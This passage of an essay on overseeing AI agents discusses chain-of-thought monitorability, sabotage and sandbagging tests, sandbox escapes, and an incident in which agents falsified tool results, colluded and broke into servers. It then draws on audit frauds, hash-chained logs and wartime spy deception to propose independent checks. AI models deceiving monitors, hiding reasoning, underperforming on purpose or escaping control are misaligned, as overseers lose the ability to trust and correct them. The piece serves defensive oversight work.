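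Even so, the jump is large. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that time horizons were doubling every nine months. That trend would have given about 7 minutes by September 2026. Even half of AISI's lower estimate for Astra would be about twice that.

Results in mathematics may overstate what models can do without written reasoning, however. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks that also covered coding, knowledge and the use of tools. On these, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The paper's abstract gives median forecasts of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, with considerable uncertainty. Astra has already passed 25 minutes in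 mathematics, but competition problems are poor evidence of whether it could plan half an hour's worth of sabotage without notes.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, reports OpenAI's own study of that question. The researchers tracked two proxies for monitorability: a model's ability to work without written reasoning, and its control over what that reasoning contains. The first improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. Both proxies are imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as OpenAI scales towards more intelligent systems.

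This is a more serious problem for the preservation case than a training mistake such as grading chains of thought, which a developer can stop doing. Predicting text better is the main aim of the first stage of training, and draganover compiles evidence from several sources that better prediction goes along with more unwritten reasoning. If that is right, part of the loss of readable reasoning comes with the capability itself, and a developer can avoid it only by giving up some capability or offsetting the effect. draganover proposes that every leading lab publish how the two change together in its models, as OpenAI has done.

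### What monitors still catch

Monitors in real use read actions as well as reasoning, and they still work well against Astra. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught nearly all of the sabotage. When Astra was instructed to attack a decoy system, such a monitor caught every successful attack, including those in which Astra wrote no reasoning. Destructive actions tend to be incriminating in themselves. The monitors did make mistakes, and one accepted Astra's claim that a forbidden change was a permitted test.

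Reading an agent's actions helps much less when the misconduct is doing a job badly on purpose. An agent that deliberately fails a test of its abilities can take the same actions as one that can't pass. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, and concluded that the company probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried this covertly. Overseers most need to know what the model was thinking in such cases, but Astra can keep that out of its written reasoning.

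Monitors that see only actions are also becoming less effective in some settings. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

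OpenAI also tested for hidden coding, in which a model conceals the reasoning it needs inside text that seems to be about something else. It gave Astra mathematics problems that the model could not solve without writing, and told it to solve them secretly during a programming job. Astra solved them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can probably evade monitors only on tasks that take little or no written reasoning. This is the best current evidence for the argument from necessity. However, the test favoured the monitor, which was looking for the right kind of reasoning, and the range of tasks that models can do without writing is growing.

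OpenAI replies more broadly that monitoring was always meant to be a second layer of protection, which also lets the company see what its models do. It regards the model's alignment as the main safeguard, for which "there is no substitute". It considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

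Developers judge how well aligned a model is partly by monitoring it, but flags can fall either because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor detects less. OpenAI's results suggest that less misbehaviour explains at least part of the fall for Astra, which also did better in tests based on what it did rather than what it wrote. But models may behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about alignment in either direction. It could detect the model's awareness only because Astra wrote it down. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers lose some of their protection against a badly aligned model and some of their ability to tell whether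 they have one.

OpenAI seems to accept much of this. It has committed not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It has not yet given a figure for the limit.

### What preserving it would take

Some measures are easy to adopt. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. Developers can also run models at higher reasoning effort when the stakes justify it, since longer reasoning is still easier to monitor.

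Further training may be able to restore monitorability that earlier training has damaged. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. No monitor takes part in the scoring, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The method improved monitorability in all three models it was tried on, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. The result is encouraging, but a model that has learned under artificial pressure to leave things out of its reasoning may be easier to repair than one that no longer needs to write them down.

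Other measures would require developers to give something up. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It adds that other considerations could outweigh readability. For instance, scoring the reasoning directly might make models safer overall, even if monitors could then learn less from it. A company that turns down such a change also gives up the added capability, while its competitors remain free to adopt it.

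In November 2026, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argued that capability should not come at the expense of scrutability, meaning how far outsiders can examine why a system acted as it did. This fits how courts already work, because liability often depends on reasons. If the programmer's customer sued over the missing cent, the changed test file would be the same whether the agent had misunderstood the rounding rule or had wanted to make a failing test go away. A court would want to know which, and the chain of thought might be the only record that shows it.

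A legal duty would also apply to every developer at once, unlike a voluntary commitment, but it is hard to define what would satisfy it. If the rule required a chain of thought of a certain length, developers could easily meet it with text that has no bearing on the answer. A rule based on a measured score would be better, but the model can affect the score. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable, its measured monitorability fell, and prompting it to be more monitorable did not raise it. A regulator would therefore need to test models itself, or have an independent party test them, with access to the raw reasoning.

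### How long this may last

In May 2026, AISI reported on how durable current oversight is, after interviewing 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. The report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), concludes that oversight currently depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, and that many of these are likely to erode. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Each is uncertain, but together they make some decline likely unless developers act to prevent it.

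The report ranks chain-of-thought reasoning as the most informative signal available to monitors, and finds it under significant threat. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, but only where the actions themselves make the harm obvious. Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, which undermines the audits that developers run before release. Another threat, which has little to do with reasoning, is that future systems might store memories and exchange messages in numerical formats that people can't read, rather than in text as current systems do.

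None of the possible replacements for readable reasoning can yet make up for its loss. White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, range from simple tools that developers have begun to use in products to experimental ones that are not ready for broad safety-critical use. Training models to be more forthcoming, for example by confessing to misconduct, is mostly at an early stage, and its effects may not carry over from training to real use. Many of the experts still thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as models stop needing to reason in text. They disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text will take over.

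Taylor and colleagues rate likelihood and severity only for the period before AI research is fully automated. In AISI's December follow-up, based on its testing since May, they report that many of the properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

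## Evidence from outside parties in auditing and forensic accounting

Financial auditors faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. The company under audit writes most of the records its auditor reads, and a dishonest company can write false ones. Auditors therefore give more weight to evidence that comes from outside the company and reaches them directly. They want an independent channel, a source of evidence that the party under oversight neither produces nor controls. Large frauds have tested this rule since the 1930s, and several succeeded because the company produced or controlled a source that looked independent.

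### How auditors rank evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, contains a general ranking:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else.
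- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
- The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

Evidence from outside a company can be altered before it reaches the auditor. For example, a finance director who hands over a bank statement has had a chance to change it. The PCAOB recently added a rule for electronic information of this kind, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor has to find out where the company got the information and what the company did with it, then test either the information itself for changes or the company's controls over it. Similarly, a tool result in an AI agent's transcript comes from a program the agent did not write, but it may pass through systems the agent can alter.

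The standard also states that auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, and that questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself. It doesn't require auditors to be experts at spotting forged documents. How a document reaches them therefore matters more, because auditors who can't recognise a good forgery can still make it hard for anyone to deliver one.

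### The steps of an external confirmation

Auditors usually get outside evidence through external confirmation, a reply that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. For example, if a company reports that it has $5 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets out the current procedure, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

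1. The auditor decides which accounts to confirm. If the company decided, it could leave out the false ones.
2. The auditor identifies someone at the bank who knows the balance and makes sure that the address is right. The auditor also considers anything that suggests this person might have a reason to give a false answer.
3. The auditor sends the request and receives the reply, with nobody from the company in between. If the bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send the reply again.
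4. The auditor looks for signs that someone has intercepted or altered the exchange. The reply may come from a different address from the one on the request, carry no signature, or lack a copy of the original request.
5. If the bank gives a different figure, the auditor investigates. If the bank doesn't reply, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website. An oral answer alone counts as no reply.

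The wording of the request also matters. The auditor can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence because the bank can't just sign without looking up the figure, but fewer recipients may reply because it takes more effort. A negative confirmation, which asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, gives much weaker evidence because silence may mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter. Under the standard, auditors cannot rely on a negative confirmation alone.

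Many banks now answer auditors only through an electronic intermediary. The auditor then has to check that the intermediary can prevent tampering, and must not use it if the audited company could override its safeguards, for example because the company owns a share of it.

For cash held by third parties, auditors must either obtain confirmation or look directly at records that the outside party keeps. The same applies to money that customers owe, unless experience shows that this won't work. Auditors do not always follow these rules. In explaining the new standard, the PCAOB (2023) reported that its inspectors had found audits in which the company's staff helped to send or receive the confirmations, and others in which the auditor did nothing to check who had sent an electronic reply.

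### Replies that came from the fraudsters

The requirement to confirm customers' debts goes back to McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company whose accounts turned out in December 1938 to be partly fictitious. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) summarised the evidence for its members. On the balance sheet for the end of 1937, about $10 million of the $44.3 million in inventories and about $9 million of the $25.8 million in customers' debts did not exist. The president and two other senior employees, all brothers living under assumed names, had allegedly invented a trade in crude drugs with help from a fourth brother outside the company.

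The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They checked invoices, shipping papers and stock records, and compared prices with those in trade journals. They also saw a credit report on the firm that guaranteed the sales agent. Most of these documents were false, including the shipping papers and the credit report. The sales agent, the firm that supposedly collected the money, and the five Canadian suppliers that supposedly stored the drugs were all dummy organisations run by an accomplice of the brothers.

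The auditors had obtained external confirmations of the inventory from the five suppliers, each of which wrote directly to the auditors' offices to state how much stock it was holding. The company's staff never handled these letters, but the fraudsters were behind them. An auditor who asks an outside party for evidence needs a separate reason to believe that the party exists and is independent.

The auditors did not write to the customers. The president had asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts looked excellent and showed large collections after the end of the year. The forgers could perhaps have answered for the customers as they did for the suppliers, but it would have been harder with more than 700 balances from the crude drug trade. Each invented customer would have needed an address where someone would reply, and any real firm might have denied owing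 anything.

In 1939 the profession changed its rules to require auditors to confirm customers' debts and watch the company count its inventory. An auditor who attends the count doesn't have to trust a supplier's letter, because they would see if the drugs were missing from the warehouse. A fraudster could still fill the boxes with something else, but that takes much more effort than forging a letter.

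A forged bank letter supported almost all the cash reported by Parmalat, an Italian dairy group with 36,000 employees. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, claimed to hold 3.95 billion euros in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2003), Bonlat's auditors certified its 2002 accounts on the basis of the forged confirmation.

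Parmalat's former finance chief testified that he and his colleagues had picked Bank of America at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer, according to Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*. A letter bearing the name of a Bank of America employee, dated March 6, 2003, listed three accounts together worth about $4.7 billion. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reports that the employee denied signing the letter and the bank denied receiving a request for it. Grant Thornton, the auditor, had prepared a request, but it was unclear whether the firm mailed it or let the Parmalat subsidiary do so.

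In December, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank directly. The bank answered with a three-line fax. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the bank had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the March letter was false. (Storelli dates the fax to December 9, while a report in the Taipei Times (2003) dates the bank's answer to December 17.) Parmalat was insolvent before the end of the month. If the request Grant Thornton had prepared about a year earlier had reached the bank, it would probably have ended the fraud then.

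Russell Wasendorf, the owner of the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, kept up a similar deception for years. He stole more than $215 million of his customers' money and hid the theft with bank statements he forged on an inkjet printer. The bank and the account were real, but Wasendorf had rented a post office box in the bank's town, and letters meant for the bank went there.

Peregrine's outside auditor made it easy for Wasendorf to forge the bank's reply. According to the CFTC (2013), the federal regulator of futures trading, she let Peregrine's staff write the confirmation request and choose the address. She then mailed it herself, in an envelope they had given her, to Wasendorf's post office box. He forged a bank employee's signature and sent it back. Mailing the request herself was part of the procedure, but it gave no protection because she hadn't obtained the bank's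 address independently.

The bank did answer once, when the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, sent its own confirmation form in May 2011. The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), brought against the bank, describes what followed. A bank employee filled in the true balance, $7.1 million, and returned the form to the NFA. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy. He produced another version showing $218,650,550, about thirty times the true balance, and sent that to the NFA too. According to Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), which summarises an outside review of the NFA's audits, nobody at the NFA reported the true figure to a superior.

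The bank itself had evidence that something was wrong. The CFTC alleges that the same employee had reviewed a 2004 Peregrine financial statement showing more than $90 million in the account, which never held more than $54 million. The bank had also accepted Wasendorf's instruction not to confirm the account's balance without his approval. It was a separate company with accurate records, but it valued his business and had little reason to look for fraud. An outside party may hold decisive evidence for years without checking it against anything.

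In 2012, the NFA began moving to electronic confirmation, in which requests would go straight to the bank. Peregrine had to give permission first. Roth (2012), testifying to the Senate for the NFA, said that Wasendorf authorised electronic confirmation on Sunday, July 8, a week after receiving the form, and attempted suicide the next day. He admitted the fraud in a note. The CFTC (2012) alleged that Peregrine had claimed to hold over $220 million when it had about $5.1 million.

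The new electronic confirmation procedure seems to have ended the fraud mainly because Wasendorf knew what the bank would answer. According to the CFTC, the NFA learned of the falsified records after his suicide attempt. Sellers of electronic confirmation credit the technology itself, and Fox (2012), in a presentation for one of them, Confirmation.com, reports that the electronic replies showed about $6 million. Asking Wasendorf's permission also gave him a week's notice, which a fraudster with somewhere to go could have used to flee.

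### When the outside party gives a false answer

A careful auditor can guard against many forged letters by checking who sent them and how they were delivered. It is harder to guard against a real outsider who lies.

The Chinese firm of Deloitte audited Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York, and had received bank confirmations that agreed with the company's books. In May 2011 Deloitte sent staff back to some of the banks. According to its resignation letter, bank staff told them that earlier confirmations were false, that balances were very different from those confirmed, and that Longtop had large loans that the earlier replies had left out. Deloitte began a second round of confirmations. Within hours, Longtop officials were calling banks to claim that Deloitte was not their auditor, and company staff seized confirmation papers on bank premises. Deloitte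 reported that Longtop's chairman then told one of its partners that there was fake cash on the books because there had been fake revenue.

Staff at local bank branches came under suspicion, and seem to have helped produce the earlier replies. If so, the auditor wrote to the right banks, but its letters reached employees who couldn't be relied on to answer honestly. A branch employee who knows the customer and depends on its business is less independent than the bank as a whole, which is a reason to ask a head office, or two people who don't work together.

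Wirecard, a German payments company, reported 1.9 billion euros in accounts managed by trustees. The money was supposedly in Singapore and then at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and both Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents showing otherwise were false. Each bank found that one of its own employees might have been involved. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

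For the earlier years, the PCAOB cites a *Financial Times* report that EY may not have confirmed the balances directly with the Singapore bank. The newspaper reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. The trustee was an outside party, but Wirecard had chosen it and it did not hold the cash. Auditors should confirm a balance with the institution that holds the account.

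Outside evidence still has value, because each of these frauds needed more people or equipment than a false entry in the company's own books would have. But its value depends on how hard it would be for the company to create, intercept or influence the source, and an auditor can judge that only by investigating the source itself.

### Rebuilding the facts from traces the firm does not control

An auditor can ask a bank for a figure because banks and companies expect such requests. Forensic accountants, who investigate suspected fraud, often work without the company's cooperation. They reconstruct what the company must have done from traces it left elsewhere, then compare the result with its books.

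Sometimes public knowledge is enough to expose a false record. One of Parmalat's invented transactions was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. Parmalat could forge the contract and the shipping papers, but the quantity could still be checked against Cuba's population, which the company didn't control. As Storelli recounts, the finance chief himself acknowledged that the powder would have made about 60 gallons of milk for every person in Cuba.

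The investigation of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with about 4,500 shops, took much more work. In January 2020, the investment firm Muddy Waters published an anonymous report claiming that Luckin was inflating its sales. The investigators had employed 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff to watch the shops, record about 11,260 hours of video covering 981 full shop-days, and collect 25,843 receipts. From the video, they calculated that Luckin had overstated the number of items sold per shop per day by at least 69% in the third quarter of 2019 and 88% in the fourth. They used the receipts to estimate how many items customers bought at a time and what they really paid.

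Luckin printed the receipts, so they were not independent evidence in origin. But thousands of customers held them, so the company could no longer change them to match a later version of its accounts. The order numbers were less reliable. They should have risen by one with each online order, but the report found that shops skipped numbers during the day. The count therefore exceeded the number of customers on the video, and anyone relying on the order numbers alone would have confirmed the false sales.

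Muddy Waters was betting that Luckin's shares would fall, so readers had reason to distrust it. Luckin denied the claims, but in April 2020 it disclosed that employees appeared to have fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan of sales over the last three quarters of 2019.

Regulators investigating Bernard Madoff did not make a far easier check that was available to them. Madoff told clients he was trading shares in large American companies for them, but for years he bought nothing. Genuine holdings would have appeared at the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares and records who owns them. According to the 2009 report of the SEC's inspector general, Madoff gave investigators his account number there in 2006 and assumed they would call on Monday and uncover the fraud. They never checked whether the trades had taken place. Examiners in an earlier inquiry had drafted a request to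 another body for trading data, but did not send it because the reply would have taken too long to review. Regulators kept questioning Madoff and reading documents he supplied, and the fraud lasted until he confessed in December 2008.

A single question to the right institution would have settled this case, whereas outsiders spent thousands of hours on Luckin to estimate a figure that the company could have disputed. Before reading the subject's own records, an overseer would do well to ask who else must have a record if the subject's account is true.

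### Danish taxpayers and third-party reports

Famous frauds are a biased sample. They show how outside evidence can fail, but not how well it works in ordinary use. The best evidence on that comes from taxes, where outside parties report some income but not the rest.

For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. In Denmark, employers, banks and other institutions report most income directly to the authority. People report the rest themselves, including much of what the self-employed earn. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people, saying either that they would certainly be audited or that half of their group would be.

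The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. A previous audit or a threatening letter made people declare more self-reported income, but neither had any effect on third-party income, where there was little left to correct.

These results suggest that most Danes who pay full tax on their wages do so because they can't easily evade it. Honesty probably plays some part, but it would not easily explain why people evade so much less on wages than on other income. However, auditors may find nothing when an employer and a worker agree on a false wage, or on cash payments that neither reports. The measured gap between the two kinds of income therefore doesn't show what happens when the third party takes part in the evasion, and Longtop and Wirecard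 are better evidence on that question.

Third-party reporting is automatic, unlike an audit confirmation, which someone must request. The employer reports every wage, whether or not anyone is suspicious, so the tax authority doesn't have to decide whom to investigate. Madoff's regulators could have obtained outside evidence, but they first had to decide to ask for it.

### Outside evidence about an AI agent

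An overseer can apply the auditor's rule to an AI agent by keeping logs where the agent can't access them and collecting records from the systems it interacted with, which are its counterparties in accounting terms.

A log is out of the agent's reach only if the agent can neither change the stored record nor control the system that records it. A common arrangement is a gateway, a separate machine that all of the agent's network traffic must pass through. The gateway can list every connection, regardless of which tool the agent used or what the transcript shows. Storing the transcripts somewhere safer would not have helped in the July incident, because the agents falsified tool results before the system recorded them.

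Counterparty records don't depend on the agent's own machine. Many already exist, because banks, shops and computer services keep them for their own purposes.

| Question about an agent's run | Agent-side record | Outside record | How the outside record could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files did it change? | Tool calls | Change history on the version-control server | The agent has administrator rights on the server |
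| Did it pay the supplier? | A receipt copied into its answer | The bank's payment record | The payment went to an account that the agent had opened |
| Whom did it email? | Its summary of the messages | The mail provider's delivery log | The agent used a second provider that nobody knew about |
| Which machines did it contact? | Commands in the transcript | The gateway's log, and logs on those machines | The agent took over the machine and edited its log |

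The investigation of the July break-in used evidence of this kind when Hugging Face compared the agents' own logs with records from its servers. Hugging Face did this after the damage was done, and because it was the victim. OpenAI had in effect been relying on negative confirmation, in which outsiders get in touch only if they notice something wrong. OpenAI heard nothing from Hugging Face until Hugging Face noticed the break-in, so the earlier silence was not evidence that the agents were behaving properly.

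The auditing procedure suggests a better approach. In the invoice run, the programmer would choose what to check and contact the version-control server herself, using an address she already had rather than a link in the agent's closing message. She would request every change made from the agent's account that afternoon. If she checked only whether the agent had changed the invoice program, she might confirm that it had and never learn that it also changed the test. The broader request is the equivalent of a blank form, and for software it takes no more work than a yes-or-no question. She shouldn't let the agent run the query or pass on the result, since that would repeat the mistake of Peregrine's auditor.

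An AI agent with a web browser may be able to create its own equivalent of McKesson's dummy suppliers by opening accounts, renting a server or setting up a website, and then citing it as an outside source. It can do this much faster than the brothers behind the McKesson fraud could. Checking that a counterparty existed before the run began, and that someone other than the agent chose it, would rule out the simplest versions of this fraud. Another AI agent is a doubtful counterparty, especially if it runs on the same model, since the agents in the July incident readily helped one another.

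It is less clear whether outside records would deter agents as they seem to deter Danish taxpayers. The agents in the July incident expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any agent that had cheated, and many responded by looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A taxpayer who knows his employer has already reported his wages can't do much about it, and the same might hold for an agent facing a record it can't reach. But an agent that believes someone will check may also use that belief to work out which record to attack.

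A company whose systems an agent has used may also not want to share its records, which can contain other people's data. Auditors already have trouble getting responses, and the PCAOB notes that many companies, for fear of fraud, tell their customers not to answer unexpected messages about their accounts. A developer could avoid some of this trouble by arranging for automatic reports in advance. For instance, it could give its agents credentials that identify them and have frequently used services report how those credentials are used. But an agent that used stolen credentials, as the agents in July did, would not appear in the reports under its own name.

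Outside evidence also has limits that better procedures won't remove. A bank can confirm what is in an account, but not that the company has no accounts elsewhere. Similarly, each server's records cover only that server, so the overseer has to know which servers to check. The gateway helps because it covers everything that passes through it. And some misconduct doesn't involve a counterparty at all. If an agent deliberately does poor research or hides how capable it is, the outside records may match the transcript in every detail.

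### How a tamper-evident log works

Outside records are useful only if nobody changes them between the event and the check, and for an AI agent the check may come weeks after the event. Access controls can prevent changes, but they fail if an intruder gets administrator rights. With a tamper-evident log, a reader can still detect any changes the intruder makes to old entries.

The usual method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while the smallest change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second piece of data with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, the recorder proceeds as follows:

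1. It writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, joins it to the first hash, and calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It continues in this way, so that each new hash depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside, who keeps them.

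To check the log, a reader repeats the whole calculation from the first entry and compares the result with the hash the outsider kept.

A small example shows why this works. Each entry is a number, and each new code is the last three digits of the previous code times 31 plus the new entry. Suppose the log of the invoice run has the entries 17 (opened the test), 42 (changed the test) and 8 (ran the test). Starting from zero, the first code is 17. The second is 17 × 31 + 42 = 569. The third is 569 × 31 + 8 = 17,647, which leaves 647. The recorder sends 647 to the programmer.

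Later, the agent gets into the log and replaces 42 with 50, which is the entry for repairing the invoice program. The second code becomes 577 and the third becomes 895. The programmer has 647, so she knows that someone has altered the log, but she can't tell from the code alone which entry changed.

In the toy version, the agent could avoid detection by also changing the last entry from 8 to 760, which brings the final code back to 647. Real hash functions make this infeasible. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-digit binary code, and the only known way to match a particular code is to try an impossibly large number of alternatives.

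A hash chain protects a log mainly because an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash. If the only copy is on the same machine as the log, an agent with full control of that machine can change an entry, recalculate every later hash and leave a consistent chain. It can also delete entries from the end. A log that stops after 17 and 42 has a correct final code of 569, and only someone who knows that there were three entries, or that the code should be 647, will notice that one is missing. The outside copy doesn't protect entries written since it was last updated, so if the recorder sends a hash every minute, an intruder can rewrite up to a minute of entries.

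Secret keys can narrow that gap. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey described a log in which the recorder adds a code to each entry using a secret key. After each entry, it hashes the key to make a new one and erases the old one. A trusted outsider keeps the first key and can recalculate all the others. An intruder finds only the current key and can't work backwards to earlier ones, so it can't produce valid codes for altered entries from before the break-in. It can still forge entries made after the break-in.

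Hash chains and changing keys protect entries that the recorder has already written, but they don't show whether a new entry is true. In the invoice run, the recorder would hash a faked "1 passed" just as it would a real one, and every later check would confirm that nobody had altered it. If the NFA had put Wasendorf's forged form into such a log on the day it arrived, the log would have preserved both the form's false figure of $218,650,550 and the $7.1 million that the bank had reported.

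A phone call to the bank would still have easily exposed the forged form. The comparable check for an agent is to match each entry in its protected log with a record made by the system it acted on. If the agent's log shows a change to one file and the version-control server shows changes to two, one of the records is incomplete. The hash chain at least rules out someone having edited the agent's log afterwards to make the two agree.

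## How intelligence services test a source that may be controlled

An auditor who writes to a bank can usually assume an honest answer, but an intelligence service can't assume that its spies report honestly. A spy in enemy territory may work for the enemy from the start, or may change sides after an arrest and go on reporting as before. A cautious service therefore treats any channel as possibly controlled by the enemy, and trusts a report only when evidence the enemy doesn't control confirms it.

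An overseer who takes this view of AI agents can test a model without first deciding whether it is honest. She asks what evidence would look different if it were dishonest, and collects that evidence in a way the model can't influence. Intelligence services have often failed to do this, and some kept believing controlled sources for years.

### Radio messages from the Netherlands

During the Second World War, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that supported resistance movements, parachuted saboteurs and radio operators into the German-occupied Netherlands. One radio operator, Huub Lauwers, landed in November 1941. The Germans caught him on March 6, 1942, and persuaded him to keep transmitting to London under their control.

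SOE gave each operator security checks, deliberate errors to put in every message, which only the operator and SOE were supposed to know. If the checks were missing, London was meant to conclude that the operator was a prisoner or an impostor. Lauwers left his out, and London accepted his messages anyway. He also put the letters "CAU" and "GHT" into the beginning and end of messages, and nobody acted on that either.

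The Germans used the link to ask for more people and supplies, and were waiting when they landed. They ran the radios of several other captured operators in the same way, reporting invented resistance groups and successful sabotage. Whenever London asked for someone to come home, the Germans reported that the person had met with a sudden misfortune. The Germans captured more than 50 people sent from Britain, and only a few survived the war.

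Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, became suspicious because the messages from the Netherlands contained no coding mistakes. Operators in hiding made such mistakes, and much of his job was to decipher the garbled messages. Marks inferred that expert German cryptographers were encoding the Dutch traffic, and in January 1943 he reported that the Germans probably held all or nearly all of SOE's people in the Netherlands.

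The strength of this inference depends on how often genuine operators make mistakes. If one genuine message in ten is indecipherable, the probability of 50 clean messages in a row is about 0.5% (0.9^50). If the rate is one in twenty, the probability is about 8%, and Marks would have needed a longer run to be as sure. (Both rates are invented.) The Germans could have defeated the test by adding a few mistakes, but they would have had to know that someone in London was counting them.

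Marks also describes two active tests. German operators usually ended their transmissions with "HH", for "Heil Hitler". When a British operator signed off with "HH", the operator at the other end instantly answered "HH". The sign-off would have baffled a British-trained operator. Marks then sent a message too garbled for any ordinary SOE operator to read, though a German cryptographer could, and the reply showed that someone had read it.

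A security check works only if the prisoner keeps it secret, and an interrogator may get it out of him. Marks's two tests needed no help from the prisoner, because one relied on a German habit and the other on a skill that the real operator lacked. Both tests come from Marks's own account, written about forty years later, which may be neater than the events were. He writes that his superior told him not to discuss his findings with anyone.

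London also had evidence that the Germans had not fabricated. Air force crews noticed that they reached the Netherlands without opposition, that the landing areas were "too bloody perfect", and that the Germans fired on them as they flew home. The air force lost 12 aircraft in less than a year and suspended the flights after May 1943. That autumn two of the prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped to Switzerland and reported the whole operation. The Germans had expected this and sent London a message, supposedly from another SOE spy, that the two men had changed sides. The British judged these two independent witnesses by that message, although it came from the source the men were accusing, and imprisoned them when they reached London until after the Normandy landings.

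Too much suspicion can also do harm. After the Germans ended the operation on April 1, 1944, with a mocking message to SOE, the British distrusted the Dutch resistance as a whole. The British airborne division that landed at Arnhem in September 1944 had orders not to cooperate with the resistance, so it lacked intelligence that it badly needed.

### German spies run from London

In Britain the positions were reversed. MI5, the British Security Service, caught German spies or accepted their surrender, and turned many of them into double agents, who pretend to work for one service while working for another. Every spy Germany sent to Britain seems to have ended up in British hands, except possibly one who killed himself.

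Wulf Schmidt parachuted into Cambridgeshire on September 19, 1940. The British expected him because a captured colleague had revealed when he would arrive. Schmidt worked for MI5 until 1945, and the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

A German controller with doubts about Schmidt could compare his reports with those of other spies in Britain. Agreement between them would have been good evidence if they had been working separately, but MI5 decided what all of them reported and made sure their stories fitted together. In May 1941 the Germans parachuted in Karel Richter, partly to find out whether Schmidt was under British control. The police arrested Richter soon after he landed.

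The Germans did have one independent check on their spies in 1944, when they were firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The bombs tended to fall short, and MI5 had its double agents send misleading reports of where they landed so that the Germans would not correct the range. Some bombs carried radio transmitters, which correctly showed that they were falling short. Max Wachtel, the officer in charge of the launches, saw that the two sources disagreed. He had heard that the spies were completely reliable, so he decided the transmitters must be faulty.

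British codebreakers were reading much of the German intelligence service's radio traffic, so MI5 could see whether one of its false reports had been passed on and whether German officers believed it. The officers wrote these messages for one another and thought their ciphers were secure, so they had no reason to slant them for a British reader. The traffic was also likely to mention any spy MI5 had missed. Bank confirmations don't give auditors similar protection, because a bank can't tell them about accounts elsewhere.

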